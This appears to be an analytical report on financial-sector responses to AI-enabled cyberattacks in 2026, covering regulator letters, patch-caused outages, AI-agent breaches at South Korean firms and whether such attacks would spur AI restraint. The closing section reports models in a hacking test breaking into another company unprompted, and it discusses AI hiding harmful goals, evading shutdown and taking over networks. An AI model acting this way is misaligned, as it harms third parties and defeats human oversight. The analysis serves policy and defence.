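The British statement came early and left firms a lot of freedom. According to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*, the authorities encouraged firms to use automated defences that could respond about as fast as AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted firms to track flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software more closely. Linklaters points out that British firms already have legal duties to withstand disruption, and expects regulators to hold senior managers to account under those duties. A bank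 could ignore the advice about automated defences, but it might have to explain that decision if an attack later stopped its payments.

The ESRB, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, can't give orders to banks, but its warning is notable because it was issued without waiting for a disaster. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB acknowledges that there was little data on how such models performed in the real world, but considers the available evidence consistent. People who hope for action before a major incident could fairly count this as a success, at least at the stage of promises and rules.

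The ECB's letter went furthest. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the ECB told the chief executives of the large banks it supervises to assess the new threat without delay. Each bank had to write a plan with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and dates. The team supervising each bank would then discuss the plan with it and monitor progress, and the ECB would compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the letter also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

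The letter set a 31 October deadline for the plans but let each bank propose its own dates for the repairs, so a bank could meet the deadline without having installed anything. A uniform deadline for repairs would have been hard to set, because the ECB didn't know which flaws each bank would find. The letter set out what supervisors expected and was not a new law, although few banks would ignore it. CISA's June order was more specific, with a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, but it did not apply to banks.

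US bank supervisors were less prescriptive. In a speech on 29 September, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents but that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*). Two weeks later Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in their defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions are mostly about the banks' own AI, so a regulator would learn little from the answers about how many old flaws remained in a bank's payment systems.

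The ECB took three months to send its letter and less than seven to collect the plans. That was slower than the three-week response for US pipeline operators in 2021, but much faster than SWIFT, whose customers first had to report on their controls 23 months after the Bangladesh theft.

### What banks had done by the ECB's deadline

The clearest sign of a response to Mythos itself comes from Bank of America. Between April and June 2026 it took on 1,000 contractors to work on fixing flaws that Mythos and other models had found, according to Tech Times UK's *Bank of America Hires 1,000 Extra Staff in Frantic Race* (2026). The bank must therefore have begun within 12 weeks of the announcement, before the ECB's letter and the autumn attacks. About 3,000 of its own employees also worked on the repairs, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026).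 As with the traffic-flooding attacks of 2012, a very large US bank started work without waiting for a regulator to set a deadline.

Bank of America's effort cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Colliander (2026), *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen*. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, first gave figures in a television interview on 14 October. This spending is better evidence of hardening than a promised budget, because the bank had already hired people to make repairs. But the public figures cover only staff and money, not how many flaws the bank found, how many it fixed or how long the average fix took. Moynihan disclosed them about six months after the announcement, so for most of that time other banks had little public information about how much work to expect.

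Other banks also responded, but the evidence about them is vaguer than for Bank of America. In May Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reported that banks in the United States, Europe and Japan were reviewing old systems and speeding up repairs. In December ING's chief technology officer, Daniele Tonella, said that the most capable models were "accelerating massively" the speed at which attackers could target institutions. He also said AI was forcing banks to overhaul their defences, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). ING is one of the large banks the ECB supervises, and Tonella was describing an overhaul still in progress five weeks after the ECB's deadline and almost eight months after the Mythos announcement.

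The ECB had not reported any results by 7 December, when its chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, said it was still assessing the banks' plans and would share its findings with them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The German technology site Dr. Web also reported the review that day (Seyfferth, *EZB prüft Banken-Pläne gegen Cyberangriffe mit KI*, 2026). Even good plans would only be evidence for the second stage of response, which consists of promises and rules.

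The ECB's latest annual review, a separate exercise, gives some idea of where banks started. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that almost three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. The scores are more worrying than the 92% because they are an overall judgement, whereas the 92% includes any bank with even one deficiency. Neither figure measures the effect of the action plans, which banks had submitted only three weeks before the article appeared.

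When the ECB asked for the plans, it also postponed the deadline for banks' annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The delay presumably gave the banks' security staff more time for the plans and the repairs, but supervisors will wait five more months for standard answers they could compare with earlier years.

The sector passed the first of the five stages of response within weeks. In May, City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* reported that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey had warned that the new models could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and that a British minister had urged hundreds of business leaders to improve their defences. The second stage, promises and rules, was well under way by the end of October, and some large banks had reached the third and were installing fixes. The fourth stage is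 a measured fall in exposure, but there are no public figures on sector-wide patching times before and after April or on the results of recovery tests. It is too early to judge the fifth, lower losses.

### What smaller institutions received

Bank of America's repair team is larger than the entire staff of most US banks. Small banks can't copy that response, so their safety depends largely on what others do for them. Digital Watch reported in May that smaller institutions were relying on intelligence shared by larger banks. Such sharing works well for a flaw in a common product, because one bank's discovery helps the others that use it. It helps much less with a program that a local supplier wrote for three savings banks, since large banks have no reason to examine it.

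Adrian and colleagues see the same problem between countries. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software as banks in rich ones, but have fewer security staff and less access to the best defensive models. They also rely more on small suppliers, which can take longer to release patches. If a Glasswing partner fixes a shared product, these banks may be slow to install the patch, and they could be worse off until they do, because a published patch also helps attackers.

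Supervisors have to choose how much to demand of small banks. Bowman prefers to tailor oversight to a bank's size, which would spare small banks paperwork they can't afford. But attackers may still target them, since SWIFT found that all of the thieves' targets in the attacks it reviewed in 2019 were smaller banks. The ECB sent its letter only to the large banks it directly supervises, so the letter isn't evidence about the thousands of other banks in Europe.

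### Outages from rapid patching

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the week of 16 November. US regulators contacted lenders to make sure the problems were contained and not caused by a cyberattack, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Officials said they had found no sign of an attack. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked the outages to patches that had gone wrong.

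On 24 November Bank of America's chief executive, Moynihan, also said that rapid security patching in response to AI had caused the recent disruption at banks, and assured customers that their money was safe (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Bank executives had reportedly told Congress much the same. Banks have some reason to prefer this explanation, because a botched patch is less embarrassing than a break-in or years of neglect. But it also fits other evidence. The National Security Agency gave Congress a similar explanation for the failure of its own internal network that week, according to the *Washington Sun* report summarised in Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. The explanation is probably right for at least some of the outages, although the public statements don't identify the patches involved.

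Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that sells automated security testing, told Reuters that banks now install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without the full round of tests. A patch can cause an outage because it changes software that other programs depend on. A payment program may rely on a quirk in the old version and stop working when the patch removes it. Banks normally look for such problems by installing the patch on a copy of their systems first.

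The number of patches would raise the risk of outages even if banks tested each one as carefully as before. Reuters, citing Qualys, reports that by mid-November Microsoft had addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, almost 20 times as many as in November 2025. If one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that installs 60 fixes a month has about a 6% chance of at least one outage that month, and a bank that installs 1,200 has about a 70% chance. The increase in risk is probably smaller than this because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, but larger bundles change more at once, which makes it harder to find the cause of a failure.

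Whether to skip the tests depends on the flaw. Let *q* be the chance that attackers use it against the bank while the tests are running, and *B* the cost of the break-in. Let *r* be the extra chance that an untested patch causes an outage, and *O* the cost of the outage. The bank should install the patch at once if

*q* × *B* > *r* × *O*.

Suppose a break-in would cost $100 million and has a 1% chance of happening while the bank tests a patch. Waiting for the tests then costs $1 million on average. If skipping them adds a 2% chance of a $20 million outage, skipping costs $0.4 million on average, so the bank should install the patch immediately. If the chance of a break-in is only 0.1%, waiting costs $0.1 million on average and the bank should test first.

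Most flaws are probably of the second kind. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told Reuters that of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%. A bank that treats every serious flaw as an emergency therefore takes a lot of unnecessary risk. But *q* is hard to estimate on the day a patch appears, and AI raises it by helping attackers turn patches into exploits within hours. Banks may also give too little weight to *O*. A bad patch can keep customers from their accounts, as attackers did in 2012 by flooding banks' websites with traffic. Adrian and colleagues point to earlier faults in the payment systems run by the ECB and the Bank of England, which showed that technical trouble there can disrupt core markets. A failed patch in such a system could affect many banks at once.

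Security specialists disagree about what the November outages mean. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the problem was poor implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack, and expects the number of new flaws to peak and then decline as the underlying software improves. That forecast may be too hopeful if Linklaters is right that each new model will find flaws the last one missed. The number could then rise again with every release, and banks would need a way to patch quickly all year round.

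Andrew Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, had foreseen some of this in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he told firms and authorities to prepare for faster patching, and for new operational problems if testing and recovery did not keep up. In early December, HSBC paused non-mandatory system changes to make room for security work, EconoTimes reported. The pause also leaves fewer other changes that could conflict with a patch. HSBC was responding to new threats to cryptography as well as to AI, and it can't postpone improvements to its services indefinitely.

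Better recovery would reduce the harm from both attacks and faulty patches. In October, European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they feared serious disruption sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of worries about major damage within six months. Clean backups and practised staff help a bank restore its systems after an attack, and many of the same preparations help after a faulty patch. If a bank can return to the previous version within minutes, it can risk installing an urgent patch with less testing.

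## What happened when AI agents were used against banks in autumn 2026?

Between 30 September and 3 November 2026, 37 South Korean financial firms reported break-ins, and an AI agent carried out much of the attack in at least some cases. The attackers copied about 473,000 records but stole only about 1 billion won (roughly $750,000). Days after the first reports, the regulator told firms to close unnecessary outside connections and look for flaws in their login checks. Banks were still reporting new breaches in December.

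### From one bank to 37 firms

Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest, reported on Thursday 1 October that attackers had taken data on about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank and BNK Busan Bank reported breaches the next day, and President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation on Sunday 4 October (Lee, 2026, *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*). KB Kookmin's breach affected only 119 customers and Hana's 89.

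The table combines figures from two articles by Park (2026), *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* and *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, and from a Korean report by 도 (2026) on the regulator's November count, *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*.

| Date in 2026 | Firms that had reported breaches | Known exposure |
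|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 1 | About 25,000 customers |
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records |
| 3 November | 37 | About 473,000 records |

The attackers mostly probed systems used by the banks' employees, contractors and loan agents, rather than the banks' core networks. They found names, phone numbers, incomes, loan limits and some national identity numbers. By early November investigators had found no stolen account passwords. The stolen money came from a few small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment firms and online lenders, where the attackers reached accounts holding pooled customer funds.

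Banks reported the first breaches, followed by savings banks and cryptocurrency firms in mid-October and insurers and investment firms later that month (전, 2026, *'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크…은행·보험·증권 20곳 뚫렸다*). These dates are when the breaches came to light, and investigators were using the attackers' internet addresses to look for further victims. An insurer that reported a breach in late October may have lost its data in September, before any bank had reported one, so the dates don't show that insurers ignored three weeks of warning.

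### The suspect and the tools

On 7 October the US security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It had traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions. These records are much better evidence than a victim normally has, because a bank sees only the requests that reach its systems and often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent sent them.

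The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese-language tool that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Firms can use such tools to test their own systems. ARTEX ran mainly on V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The attacker also used China's GLM-5.3 and the American Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. None of these models was among the most capable available that October, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public in April could not have prevented the attacks.

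CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) describes the likely suspect as a 26-year-old in China. The age comes from a CV for a security researcher in Guangdong province, which the attacker asked the AI to write. The CV could be invented, and the attacker had first entered a birth date that would have made the person 19. Police had not determined whether the attacker was one person or a group, and most of the 28 internet addresses they had linked to the attacks hid the real source.

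ARTEX's developer stopped releasing new versions because "some bad actors" had abused it, but this did not affect the copies already in circulation. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a different group using the same tool against high-value targets.

### What the banks knew beforehand

South Korean banks had plenty of warning before the attacks. After a massive data breach at the card issuer Lotte Card in 2025, the regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), repeatedly told firms to inspect their systems. Officials had been discussing the danger from AI since at least June 2026. In July, four large banking groups described their AI defences in Lee (2026), *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats*. Within about two months, attackers had taken data from three of the four.

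| Bank | AI defences reported in July | Customers affected in the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| Woori | AI platform for test attacks, launched in May | No breach reported |
| Shinhan | Test attacks with generative AI since June | About 25,000 |
| Hana | Security framework, still being introduced | 89 |
| KB Kookmin | Inspection system, still being built | 119 |

Woori's platform reportedly cut a security assessment from two weeks to less than 12 hours and found flaws that earlier tests had missed. Woori was also not on a list of breached banks as of early December, but this is weak evidence that the platform protected it. Shinhan had been using AI in its tests for about four months and reported the largest loss of the three. NH NongHyup Bank, the other member of the country's big five, was not on the list either, though it did not plan to introduce its own AI testing system until the second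 half of 2027. The attackers may not have tried very hard to breach Woori or NongHyup.

A more convincing explanation for the breaches is that the banks tested the wrong systems. Financial firms already had to commission an outside security assessment every year, but the rules did not clearly define which systems it had to cover. Many assessments therefore concentrated on core systems and left out supporting ones, according to *대형 금융사 보안 취약 점검 연 2회 확대⋯이달부터 조기 시행* (도, 2026). Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security in 2025, but a bank could spend heavily and pass its annual assessment while leaving a website for loan agents open to attack.

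The banks had also known about some flaws for a long time. 서 and 박 (2026), in *AI 해킹 비상… 은행 4777건 취약점 드러났다 [금융권 전방위 해킹]*, report that data the financial supervisor gave to parliament listed 4,777 vulnerabilities at the country's banks, some of which had gone unrepaired for long periods. The total doesn't show how dangerous these flaws were or whether the autumn attackers used any of them.

### Did customers withdraw their money?

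Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest banks in the 11 days after 30 September, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, a drop of about $15 billion (Park 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). If the breaches caused the drop, it would be an example of the first danger that IMF economists describe, in which a cyberattack frightens depositors.

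Withdrawals by the customers whose data leaked can't account for the whole fall. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana had reported about 25,200 affected customers in total, who would have had to withdraw an average of about 800 million won ($600,000) each to reach 20 trillion won. Either many other customers also withdrew money out of fear, or most of the money left for other reasons.

One likely reason is that the count starts on the last day of a quarter, when companies may hold extra cash that they pay out in the following days. The total also includes Woori and NongHyup, which had reported no breach, so money moved from Shinhan to Woori would not have changed it. A fair test would compare each bank's deposits with the same days in earlier quarters and check whether they fell more at the breached banks. The published totals don't allow this, so the timing of the fall is the only evidence that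 the breaches played a part. Fixed-term deposits fell by only about 0.3%, but customers usually forfeit interest if they withdraw these early, so even alarmed customers would be slower to move them.

Bank executives may still have believed that the breaches were driving customers away. That belief could make them spend more on security even if it was wrong.

### Inspections, pledges and a disputed barrier

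The FSC held an emergency meeting on 4 October, and by 8 October officials had reviewed 555 firms in 12 areas of security. They found deficiencies at 130 firms, or 23%. Common failures included missing patches, systems their makers no longer supported, and no security monitoring at night. The FSC's secretary general called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements after repeated instructions.

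The heads of the five largest banks apologised or promised improvements before parliament on 19 October, according to Lee (2026), *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*. KB Kookmin planned to raise its security budget from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion in 2027, an increase of at least 16%. Woori was considering raising its spending on security systems by more than 20%, and Shinhan promised the highest budget in the industry without giving a figure. These pledges belong to the second stage of response. They also focused heavily on AI defences, which do little to protect a website that a bank has overlooked and never connected to them.

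The order that followed on 5 November was much closer to hardening. The FSC told about 580 firms to check every system that outsiders could reach, including test systems and those missing from their records. A firm that found a serious flaw had to shut the service down immediately. It could reopen an important service before fixing the flaw only if it had other protections in place and its chief executive approved. This rule discourages delay, because until the flaw is fixed, either the service stays down or the chief executive has personally accepted the risk. The FSC also planned to fine firms that ignored an order to repair serious flaws.

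But the firms were to inspect themselves first, and officials would visit only if the results looked poor or revealed a serious flaw. SWIFT also began with self-reports after the Bangladesh theft, and outside assessors later found that many banks fell short.

The response would also relax the rule that South Korean financial firms must keep their internal networks separate from the internet. The separation makes it harder for an intruder to reach core systems, but it also prevents staff from using AI services that run on outside computers. The FSC had already begun granting exemptions for security work. In September it opened a second round to 75 eligible firms, from which it planned to choose 15 on 7 October (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*), by which time the attackers had already broken in.

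In November the FSC set up a task force on lifting the separation rules entirely. The first round of exemptions supported lifting them, because it had shown that AI could examine millions of lines of a firm's code within hours. But the attackers got in through outer systems and, as far as investigators have reported, took nothing from the core, so the separation may have helped to contain them. The task force is considering replacements such as "zero trust", in which every system checks each request, including those from inside the network. A bank that drops the separation before its replacement works could be worse off than it was in September.

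### Warnings from other countries

In November, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks and at technology companies that handle payments for others. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers altered business records or approvals, and the firms' ordinary systems trusted the changes and sent the money. Thieves had exploited the same kind of trust at Bangladesh Bank and, weeks earlier, at Binance.

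In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between the break-in and the harm from days to a few hours, leaving victims much less time to catch the intruders. CERT-In did not publish the sums lost, but India's cybercrime centre mentioned unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees, and blamed unpatched software and badly configured servers.

CERT-In linked a wave of attacks on Indian financial firms to a group called Crafty Falcon, which used ARTEX and similar tools. CERT-In's warning came about a month after CrowdStrike described ARTEX's role in South Korea. If the Indian thefts took place in between, attackers were quick to reuse ARTEX in a second country, but the dates of the thefts are not public.

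Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access across all industries in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com. That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, though nobody has published a count. CyberScoop reported in November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks with AI agents since September. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. Neither warning measures how much harder banks in particular have been hit.

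These attacks are different from cases where a US customer gives an AI agent the password to their own bank account. The customer has chosen to let the agent in, so the bank must decide what the agent may do and who pays if it makes a mistake, and better patching would not help. But customers' agents make attackers harder to find, because a bank that watches for automated logins will detect both.

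### Did AI or old weaknesses cause the breaches?

Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated the South Korean attacks, blames both AI and poor security. In Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, he was asked what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, and he answered, "All of it." But he also said the attacks succeeded because the systems had poor security. The tools exploited, among other things, one of the oldest and best-understood kinds of website flaw.

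The case for blaming ordinary weaknesses is that fixing them would have stopped the attacks, whoever carried them out. The British agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which it considered faster and cheaper than before but not new. Criminals have also hit many firms at once without AI, as Clop did in 2023.

However, the weaknesses had existed for years without a wave of attacks like this one. Clop's campaign depended on a zero-day that the group had probably studied for nearly two years, whereas the South Korean attacker seems to have needed only free tools and cheap models. The weaknesses explain which firms lost data, but AI is probably why so many lost it in the same few weeks.

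An invented example shows how the two causes combine. Suppose that 116 of 580 firms, or 20%, have left an outer system open. A skilled person who needs a week to examine each firm can try five in five weeks and will get into one on average. AI agents that can try all 580 in that time will get into all 116. If the sector repairs half of the open systems, the agents' victims fall from 116 to 58, while the person's fall from an average of 1 to 0.5. The same repair therefore prevents far more harm when attackers can try every firm.

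It is unclear how many of the 37 firms fit this account. According to 도 (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*, the FSC was still investigating in mid-October, a week after CrowdStrike's report, whether the attackers had used AI and whether one attacker was behind all the incidents. CrowdStrike could describe the AI's part in detail only because it had recovered the attacker's records. Without such records, investigators must infer AI use from signs such as speed, which ordinary automation can also produce. Some attacks in the official counts may therefore have involved no AI, and others may be missing because nobody recognised that AI was used. Counts of victims also leave out attacks that failed.

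### What had changed by December

The October review doesn't show that the sector hardened quickly. Officials found 425 of the 555 firms, or 77%, adequate one week after Shinhan's report, but those firms could have been adequate before the attacks began. The review also covered general practices, such as whether a firm had installed recent patches, and not whether every outer system checked its users properly. The FSC evidently didn't find the result reassuring, since it ordered a broader inspection within a month.

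The FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, gave better evidence about peers on 5 November. He complained that breaches had continued after the 4 October instructions, mostly through neglected outer systems, according to 도 (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준 [종합]*. In some cases, after one company in a financial group was breached, a second failed to prepare properly and was breached too. Companies in the same group can share details that rivals would keep from each other, so they had the best chance to learn. If Lee is right about the order of events, attackers repeated the method within about a month, and some of the best-informed peers had not closed the weakness.

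On 9 November the attackers also breached the Financial Security Institute, which supports financial firms' security. They got into a system used to assess how well those firms protect data, once again a supporting system rather than a core one. 임 (2026), in *금융보안원도 해킹 당했다…금융사 직원 개인정보 수백 건 유출 [종합]*, reports that hundreds of staff contact details and some of the documents that firms had submitted leaked.

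On 18 November, seven weeks after the first breach, the FSC published draft rules that would require large firms to have their systems assessed twice a year and every firm to keep a full list of its equipment and software. The assessments would have to cover supporting systems, which would address the gap the attackers had used. The FSC planned to introduce the wider assessments as non-binding guidance from 30 November, and aims to bring the rules into force in the first quarter of 2027. This is much faster than New York's cybersecurity regulation, whose last requirements took effect 30 months after it was proposed, though most of the work will begin only when the FSC's rules apply.

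The first part of the inspection, covering outside connections to the systems listed in firms' records, was also due by 30 November. The rest, including unrecorded systems, where forgotten websites are most likely to be, was due by the end of December. By 7 December the FSC had not published how many firms had found serious flaws, shut services down or completed repairs.

Meanwhile, the number of banks with confirmed leaks rose from four in early November to at least eight on 7 December. The latest was the state-owned Korea Development Bank, according to 김 (2026), in *산업은행 해킹 피해 공식 확인···개인신용정보 13개 항목 유출*. The bank had noticed suspicious access to its pension and banking systems only days after the first inspection deadline. The attackers may have got in that week by a route the inspection had failed to close, or they may have been inside for longer and been found because of the new checks.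 A growing count of breaches can mean either that firms are still open to attack or that they have become better at detecting it. Two months of reports can't show which is true, but repeated outside tests of the same systems could.

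## Would an AI-enabled attack on finance work as a warning shot?

An AI-enabled attack on a bank would probably do more to strengthen banks' defences than to encourage restraint in AI development, because people could blame a thief or a careless bank, and would turn to AI to stop the next attack. South Korea responded to the autumn attacks with inspections, draft rules and a plan to give financial firms easier access to AI, none of which limits AI development. The incident that did most to encourage restraint in 2026 happened outside finance and cost very little. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

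### Why a warning might come in time

Early writers on AI risk, notably Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected little or no warning, because an AI with harmful goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to achieve them. The way companies now build AI makes this less certain. They replace models often, so a model with such goals might act too early to avoid being replaced first, and fail. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could overestimate its abilities and get caught.

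Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that pushes a neglected problem up the agenda. Policy often stays the same for years and then changes a lot after such an event. Politicians also find it easier to defend a law when it responds to a real loss rather than a forecast.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have changed course partly because of an incident like this. He had written that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September 2026, he called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He admitted that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but feared that a similar, more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

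Engineers can also learn from failures. Investigators study every plane crash in detail, which is partly why flying is very safe. Some optimists expect small AI accidents to be useful in the same way, however politicians respond to them.

### Why people might not recognise it

The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who demand one are saying they will believe in a risk once an event convinces them, but they rarely specify the event. In a true near miss nothing bad happens, so a sceptic can call it a minor bug that someone has already patched. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Its threats were so obviously empty that people found them funny, and Microsoft kept adjusting the product until the story was no longer news.

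A bank theft is different because the victim really loses money. But Gwern's objection still applies to the wider danger of losing control of AI, since a sceptic can accept that AI helped to rob a bank and deny that the theft is evidence of that danger.

In the online material for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect any AI disaster that people survive to involve a fairly weak system, so the public may draw no lesson about much stronger ones. They also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause. AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

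Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical comparison is COVID-19. Some biologists had warned for years that experiments to make viruses more dangerous could cause a pandemic through a laboratory leak. Nobody has established whether a leak caused COVID-19, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone was reason enough to end the riskiest experiments. In August 2025 they found that such research was continuing with few restrictions. The comparison is most relevant to attacks whose cause remains in dispute, which could easily happen after an attack on a bank.

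A financial loss might do little to change sceptics' minds. A study by Philip Tetlock and others brought together people who disagreed about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptics put the chance at about 0.1%. They said that a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate only to 0.25%, while evidence that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down would raise it to 1%. Even the Binance theft, at $6.3 billion, was below the $10 billion threshold. Sceptics might still support limits on AI to prevent fraud, but those limits would probably be narrower.

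Some campaigners for a pause in AI development also object to their own side's talk of warning shots. They say colleagues are counting on a future disaster to persuade people for them, which is callous and assumes that people will understand the disaster when it comes. In one campaigner's example, an AI that runs hospital equipment decides to let intensive-care patients die. One hospital reports a power failure and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on a different explanation or lost interest.

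### Eight conditions and three attacks

In 2026, researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective restraint. The table applies them to three invented attacks, each run mostly by AI agents. In the first, thieves take $500 million from a large bank, which covers its customers' losses. In the second, attackers stop a country's card and bank payments for three days. In the third, attackers spend six months quietly altering balances and ownership records at a clearing house, and the false entries spread to its backups.

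| Condition | Theft | Payment outage | Corrupted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Yes, similar thefts already have | Possible | Possible, but less profitable for criminals |
| Timely, with room left to respond | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since discovery may take months |
| Visceral, so that people feel it | Weak if customers are repaid | Strong | Weak until people see wrong balances |
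| Sudden | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unexpected | No | If unusually long or widespread | Probably |
| Attributed to AI | Uncertain | Uncertain | Least likely |
| Backlash against AI development | Weak, as people blame the thieves | Possible | Weak, as people blame the clearing house |
| Response available | For banks, yes | For banks, mostly | For banks, partly |

The outage comes closest to meeting the conditions because it disrupts daily life. The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline in 2021 never touched the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for fuel and the White House got involved. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid was more sophisticated and cut off about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression outside the security profession. By the same logic, three days without card payments would alarm the public more than a theft that caused much larger losses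 but that customers never noticed.

However, an outage alone isn't enough to identify its cause. When several large US banks had outages in November 2026, officials and executives soon blamed faulty patches. An attack that month might have looked the same at first. If investigators had needed six weeks to show that AI agents were responsible, payments would have been working again for more than five weeks by then.

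Corrupted records could do the most lasting damage but give the weakest warning. The first signs would be a few customers disputing their balances, and the clearing house would reasonably suspect a clerical mistake or software fault. Protected copies of the data, like those Sheltered Harbor's members keep, help only if someone can identify a copy made before the changes began. An intruder who could alter the records might also have altered the logs that investigators need.

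The last condition is that a policy is ready and has influential supporters. Supervisors have a long list of measures for banks, but until recently few comparable measures existed for AI development. That began to change in autumn 2026, when Amodei and others published proposals for legislation.

The full list is demanding. If each of the eight conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The conditions aren't actually independent. The list may also be too strict, because the Hugging Face incident did little visible harm but led to more calls for restraint than the far more damaging breach in Mexico.

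Hardening requires much less than restraint. A bank needs to know the method of attack, expect to be a target and have a remedy it can install without rebuilding its systems, as the large US banks did in 2012. It doesn't need to know whether an AI agent or a person robbed its competitor, or to feel any hostility towards AI. An attack can therefore meet all the conditions for hardening but very few of those for restraint.

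### How three earlier incidents were received

Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025 and argued that it should keep building models that hackers could misuse in this way because the same abilities made the models crucial for defence. Congress held one hearing in response.

The breach of the Mexican government did more damage but got even less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities, with AI doing about three-quarters of the work. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that the attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and took control of the systems that run the Jalisco state government's IT.

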